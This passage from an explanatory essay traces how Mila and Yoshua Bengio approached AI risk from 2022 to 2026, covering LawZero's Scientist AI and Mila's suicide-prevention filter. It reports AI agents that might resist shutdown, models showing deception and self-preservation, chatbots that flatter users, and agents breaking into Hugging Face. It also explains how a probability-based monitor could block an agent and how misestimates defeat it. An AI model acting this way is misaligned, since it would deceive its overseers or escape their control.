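Bengio didn't think warnings about extinction had to draw attention away from AI's present harms. He said nobody ignores future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He also thought the publicity about extinction had sped up regulation that would help with present harms. Mila's programme gives some support to the idea that an institution can work on both. In February 2024 it held its first international conference on AI and human rights, with more than 200 participants. But Mila was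 growing quickly, so it didn't yet have to choose between them.

Some of the essay's premises have weakened since 2023, when Richards and colleagues could fairly point out that AI systems were easily fooled and sometimes failed at critical logical inferences. The best systems still make mistakes, but they now solve research-level problems in mathematics, work through long programming tasks on their own and do a growing share of AI research. Bengio's argument about AI speeding up its own development is therefore much less hypothetical now. The essay's reassurance about energy, that companies need to pre-train a general model only once, also looks less convincing now that they keep training larger models and building huge data centres for them. The essay's central premise, that AI depends on people to make its chips and keep its power stations running, still holds.

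### What Mila wrote about risk in its impact reports

Mila's yearly impact reports are the best record of how it wanted governments and partners to see it. Mila released the first of the three reports below less than four weeks before ChatGPT came out (Mila, 2022). It published the second after the pause letter, the AIDA campaign and the extinction statement (Mila, 2023), and announced the third in *Rising to the occasion* (Mila, 2024).

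| Year covered | Published | What Mila emphasised about risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 4 November 2022 | Responsible AI, including ethics training for students and work on the Montreal Declaration |
| 2022–23 | 25 October 2023 | "Questions and debates" about AI's effects, "even within the scientific community" |
| 2023–24 | 13 November 2024 | Mila is "at the forefront of research into the safety of AI systems" |

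The wording of the 2022–23 report is strikingly neutral, given that Bengio was one of the three people who signed its foreword. Its timeline includes a book on AI governance that Mila published with UNESCO in March 2023 and Bengio's public conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in May, but leaves out the pause letter, the AIDA letter and the extinction statement. Mila's professors were openly divided, so it probably preferred to acknowledge a debate without taking a side.

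A year later Mila was more willing to discuss safety. In the foreword to its *Impact Report 2023-2024*, Pisano, Bengio and Boivin wrote that realising AI's promise required work to understand and reduce its risks. They called human rights central to the institute's work and presented safety research as a further strength. Mila still attributed the most worrying predictions to Bengio and other "leading researchers", writing that "these experts now believe" AI might reach human level much sooner than they had expected, with major risks. This passage introduced Safe AI for Humanity, a team that Bengio had started in June 2024 to look for AI designs that are safe from the outset. Mila called the team "independent" and listed it as one of several highlights, which also included a system for identifying insects.

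The foreword also mentioned Bengio's largest public role in AI safety. In November 2023, after a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments asked him to chair an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The project followed the example of the UN's climate panel, which summarises research for governments. Bengio published an interim version in May 2024 and the full report, with 96 experts, on 29 January 2025, as Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) announced. The appointment was personal and the report covered a wide range of expert opinion, so neither shows that Mila shared Bengio's fears. But his role did give Mila a good reason to present itself as a centre for safety research.

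ChatGPT would probably have pushed Mila some way in this direction even without Bengio. Companies and public bodies wanted advice on language models, and Mila says its talks on them reached about 6,000 people in 2022–23. It already had staff for this work because it had set up a public policy team before ChatGPT and worked with the UN on AI governance, including on the UNESCO book that came out eight days before the pause letter.

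These causes explain Mila's greater attention to governance better than they explain its interest in loss of control. Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar had seen the same chatbots as Bengio and concluded that present harms should come first. This priority also followed naturally from Mila's earlier ethics work. Mila most likely added safety to that work because Bengio, its scientific director, had moved much of his own research to safety. The change had reached Mila's management by 2024, when Benjamin Prud'homme, who helped organise the human rights conference, was vice-president of "Policy, Safety and Global Affairs".

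## Why did Bengio leave the post in 2025, and what did Mila do next?

Bengio gave up the post to spend more time on AI safety research and international policy. Mila kept working on safety after he left, but on more immediate problems, such as chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users. Bengio worked on catastrophic risk mainly through LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation he launched about ten weeks after leaving the post.

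### From director to adviser

Bengio stepped down as scientific director of both IVADO and Mila in the same week. On 25 March 2025 IVADO made him a special advisor and appointed Aaron Courville, a machine-learning researcher, as interim scientific director, according to IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025). On 28 March Mila (2025) announced that Bengio would take the new position of founder and scientific advisor, and that Laurent Charlin would become interim scientific director that day. Charlin, a professor at HEC Montréal, worked on recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. He had sat on Mila's Scientific Council since 2017, according to HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila’s interim scientific director* (2025).

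Bengio remained a professor at Université de Montréal, where he supervised dozens of master's and doctoral students. He kept his Canada CIFAR AI Chair and a seat on the Scientific Council, but gave up chairing the council and the administrative work that came with it.

Mila's board wanted a seven-member committee to look for a permanent successor among the institute's own professors first, and outside only if necessary. The board and the Scientific Council appointed the committee's members, so Bengio may have had some say in who they were. The committee picked Hugo Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's, who took over on 2 September 2025. Larochelle came from Google but was also an adjunct professor at Université de Montréal.

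### The reasons Bengio gave

In Mila's announcement, Bengio said that his new research and other activities on AI safety in recent months had taken a great deal of time, which was "difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of the post. IVADO also said he wanted more time for safety research and global AI policy.

Hemmadi (2025) wrote in *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director*, a short article for The Logic, that Bengio had "stepped down in March to launch non-profit lab LawZero". This is more specific than Bengio's explanation but consistent with it. Bengio had published a proposal for LawZero's main project in February 2025, and the organisation started in June with more than 15 researchers and about US$30 million. He must have been preparing it for some time, so the "activities" he mentioned in March probably included LawZero.

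Mila, IVADO and The Logic don't suggest any other reason, such as a dispute over Mila's stance on risk. Institutions seldom publicise such disputes, but one is unlikely here because it wouldn't explain why Bengio also left his post at IVADO, and Mila was helping him set up LawZero.

### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero launched publicly on 3 June 2025. Mila's 2024–25 impact report, *Leading in a New Era*, explains that Mila had incubated LawZero and became its operating partner. The two organisations also share people. Bengio is LawZero's scientific director and co-president, and Pisano, Mila's chief executive, joined its board in January 2026.

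The first money came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. Bengio expected this money to pay for about 18 months of basic research. A grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025 raised the total to more than US$35 million.

Canada and Germany then offered far more, up to C$300 million, as LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September 2026. The full amount would be more than twice what Ottawa and Quebec together committed to Mila in their first round of funding, but LawZero may receive less. According to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026), LawZero will use the money to open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada. Computing will probably take the largest share, since LawZero had already said that computing accounted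 for the vast majority of its spending.

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, which would predict and explain things without having goals of its own. Large AI companies are building agents, which take actions to pursue goals, and Bengio fears that an agent might acquire goals nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown.

The design begins with the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, whether or not the text is true. LawZero wants to label the data so that the system can tell facts from people's opinions or claims. Suppose a company claims on its website that its new drug is safe. Scientist AI should learn only that the company said so, and then use everything else it has learned to estimate the probability that the drug is safe.

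LawZero also wants to train Scientist AI without rewarding it for the effects of its answers, so training should give it no reason to manipulate people. A chatbot rewarded for pleasing users, by contrast, may learn to flatter them. One component of Scientist AI would propose explanations, and a separate, neutral one would judge how likely each is to be right.

A company could use such a system to supervise an agent. As an invented example, suppose the agent tries to delete a set of files, and the company tolerates at most a 1% chance of serious harm. If Scientist AI estimates the chance at 3%, it blocks the deletion. If it wrongly estimates 0.5%, the deletion goes ahead. The protection therefore depends on accurate estimates, which will be hardest to make for disasters that have never happened.

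A system without goals could still be misused. Someone could ask it which steps would most probably lead to a successful attack and then carry them out, so LawZero would still need to control who uses it and for what. LawZero also has no way to make other companies put a guardrail on their agents. Even so, a system that only predicts would remove one route to losing control, the AI pursuing goals of its own.

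### Mila's AI Safety Studio

In 2025 Mila set up three studios to turn research into practical tools, one each for social projects, climate and AI safety. Mila (2025) announced the AI Safety Studio on 10 October, World Mental Health Day, and named Simona Gandrabur as its lead. Public money for AI safety pays for the studio's first project, which aims to stop chatbots from harming young people in psychological distress.

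The family of Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that long conversations with its chatbot had deepened his distress. Developers usually build protections into the chatbot itself, but these can weaken over a long conversation, according to University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer*. The Studio instead trains separate filters that can check the user's message before the chatbot receives it and the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. The filters look for intentions as well as keywords, so they should catch indirect or metaphorical references to suicide. They can then block the exchange, reword the reply or direct the user to help. The Studio plans to judge the project by how many dangerous situations the filters catch and how often they raise false alarms.

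The first product came out as a test version in mid-2026. Mila made it with Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), an organisation that distributes free safety software. The filter is light and fast enough to run on an ordinary computer, according to ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, and developers can add it to their own chatbots. Mila plans filters for other kinds of harm. The Studio also agreed to consider hackathon participants for internships. The teams were building tools for a chatbot that Kids Help Phone, a helpline, is developing. One team proposed generating realistic sample conversations by having a language model play the users.

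The Studio's filter works much like the guardrail LawZero has in mind, because in both, a separate model checks another system's output and can stop it. But the Studio's filter checks conversations for a familiar harm, and it wouldn't stop an agent from copying itself to another computer. Mila chose to begin with suicide prevention, though the Studio also plans tests for agents and research on alignment, which means making AI act on human values. Those plans are closer to Bengio's concerns.

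### What Mila said about risk after Bengio

Mila used some of its strongest language on AI risk in its 2024–25 impact report. Its passage on LawZero referred to "emerging evidence that frontier AI models are developing dangerous capabilities", including deception and self-preservation. A year earlier, Mila had attributed the most worrying predictions to "these experts". Now it treated the evidence as established, though only to explain why LawZero existed, and it still didn't mention extinction.

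Mila also took credit for Bengio's work, saying that "we" had chaired the International AI Safety Report, although governments had appointed him personally. It reported nearly $2 million in donations for his work on safety and public policy. Yet in the foreword, Pisano, Larochelle and the chairman, Pierre Boivin, set out plans for new Canadian companies and AI literacy.

Those plans match what Larochelle told BetaKit when he took the job. He said he wanted to maintain the quality of Mila's research, help professors and students commercialise it, and support start-ups. He was "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but thought businesses were ready to adopt it widely.

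Two months later, Larochelle described a research programme to Hemmadi (2025), in *Mila’s Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won’t*. He wants more of what he calls "AI and x", where computer scientists work with specialists in fields such as medicine or ecology. He has helped an ecologist count and identify trees from drone footage, which could expose fraud in projects that claim to store carbon in forests. He also thinks universities should work on problems that companies neglect, such as training AI with much less energy. Neither interview quotes him on catastrophic risk. His preferences matter because the scientific director decides which researchers can affiliate with Mila.

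In 2026 Mila kept presenting safety as part of responsible AI, and responsible AI as good for Canada's economy. Quebec gave it another $36 million in February, and Pisano said in Mila's announcement that the institute made responsible AI "a unique competitive advantage". In June the federal government published a new national strategy, AI for All. Mila welcomed it enthusiastically in *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026), and Pisano listed safety among Mila's core values. Larochelle mentioned the Studio and the Canadian AI Safety Institute as ways to guide AI's development responsibly.

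The same statement praised LawZero alongside Cohere, a company that sells language models, as proof that Canada could "build and scale world-leading commercial solutions". This was an odd way to describe a non-profit that Bengio had founded to keep safety research away from commercial pressure. Pisano also called for "an acute sense of urgency" in carrying out the strategy, but did not mention catastrophic risk.

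Safety is also not one of the six strategic research priorities on Mila's website in late 2026, two years after Mila called itself a leader in safety research. The six are health, responsible AI, environment and energy, AI for science, language and image, and robotics. The list is weak evidence of how much safety research Mila does, since that research could come under responsible AI, and Bengio's own students at Mila may work on safety regardless.

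### September 2026

The difference in tone was clearest on 15 September 2026, when Bengio told the news agency AFP that people were "losing control" of AI and that the destruction of humanity was one extreme possibility. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio saw such autonomous action as the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

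The next day LawZero announced its government funding. The day after that, Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, presented a partnership between Mila and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to develop open-source AI, which people can download and modify. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* that Ottawa had put Mila in charge of this part of the national strategy and was negotiating funding "in the tens of millions". The government was now paying LawZero to make advanced AI safe and Mila to make AI more widely available. These aims can conflict because anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, a danger similar to one that had worried Bengio in 2023. The conflict is small as long as Mila's models are much weaker than the best ones.

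Bengio then took his warnings to the UN Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, which he published on 23 September, he called the dangers "real and imminent" and named three: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted governments to license the most powerful AI and require its developers to carry liability insurance. Under his proposal, developers would also have to convince independent experts that a system was safe before training it, and again before releasing it. He rejected the companies' argument that competition left them no choice, saying they could slow down if they wanted to.

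Mila publicised Bengio's signature on the pause letter in 2023. Its news page for late August to mid-November 2026 lists the Mozilla partnership, a German research partnership and a project on wildfires, but not the UN speech or LawZero's funding. LawZero can now publicise some of this itself, and Bengio's website still directs journalists to Mila's press office. The omissions therefore look more like a division of labour than a disagreement with Bengio.
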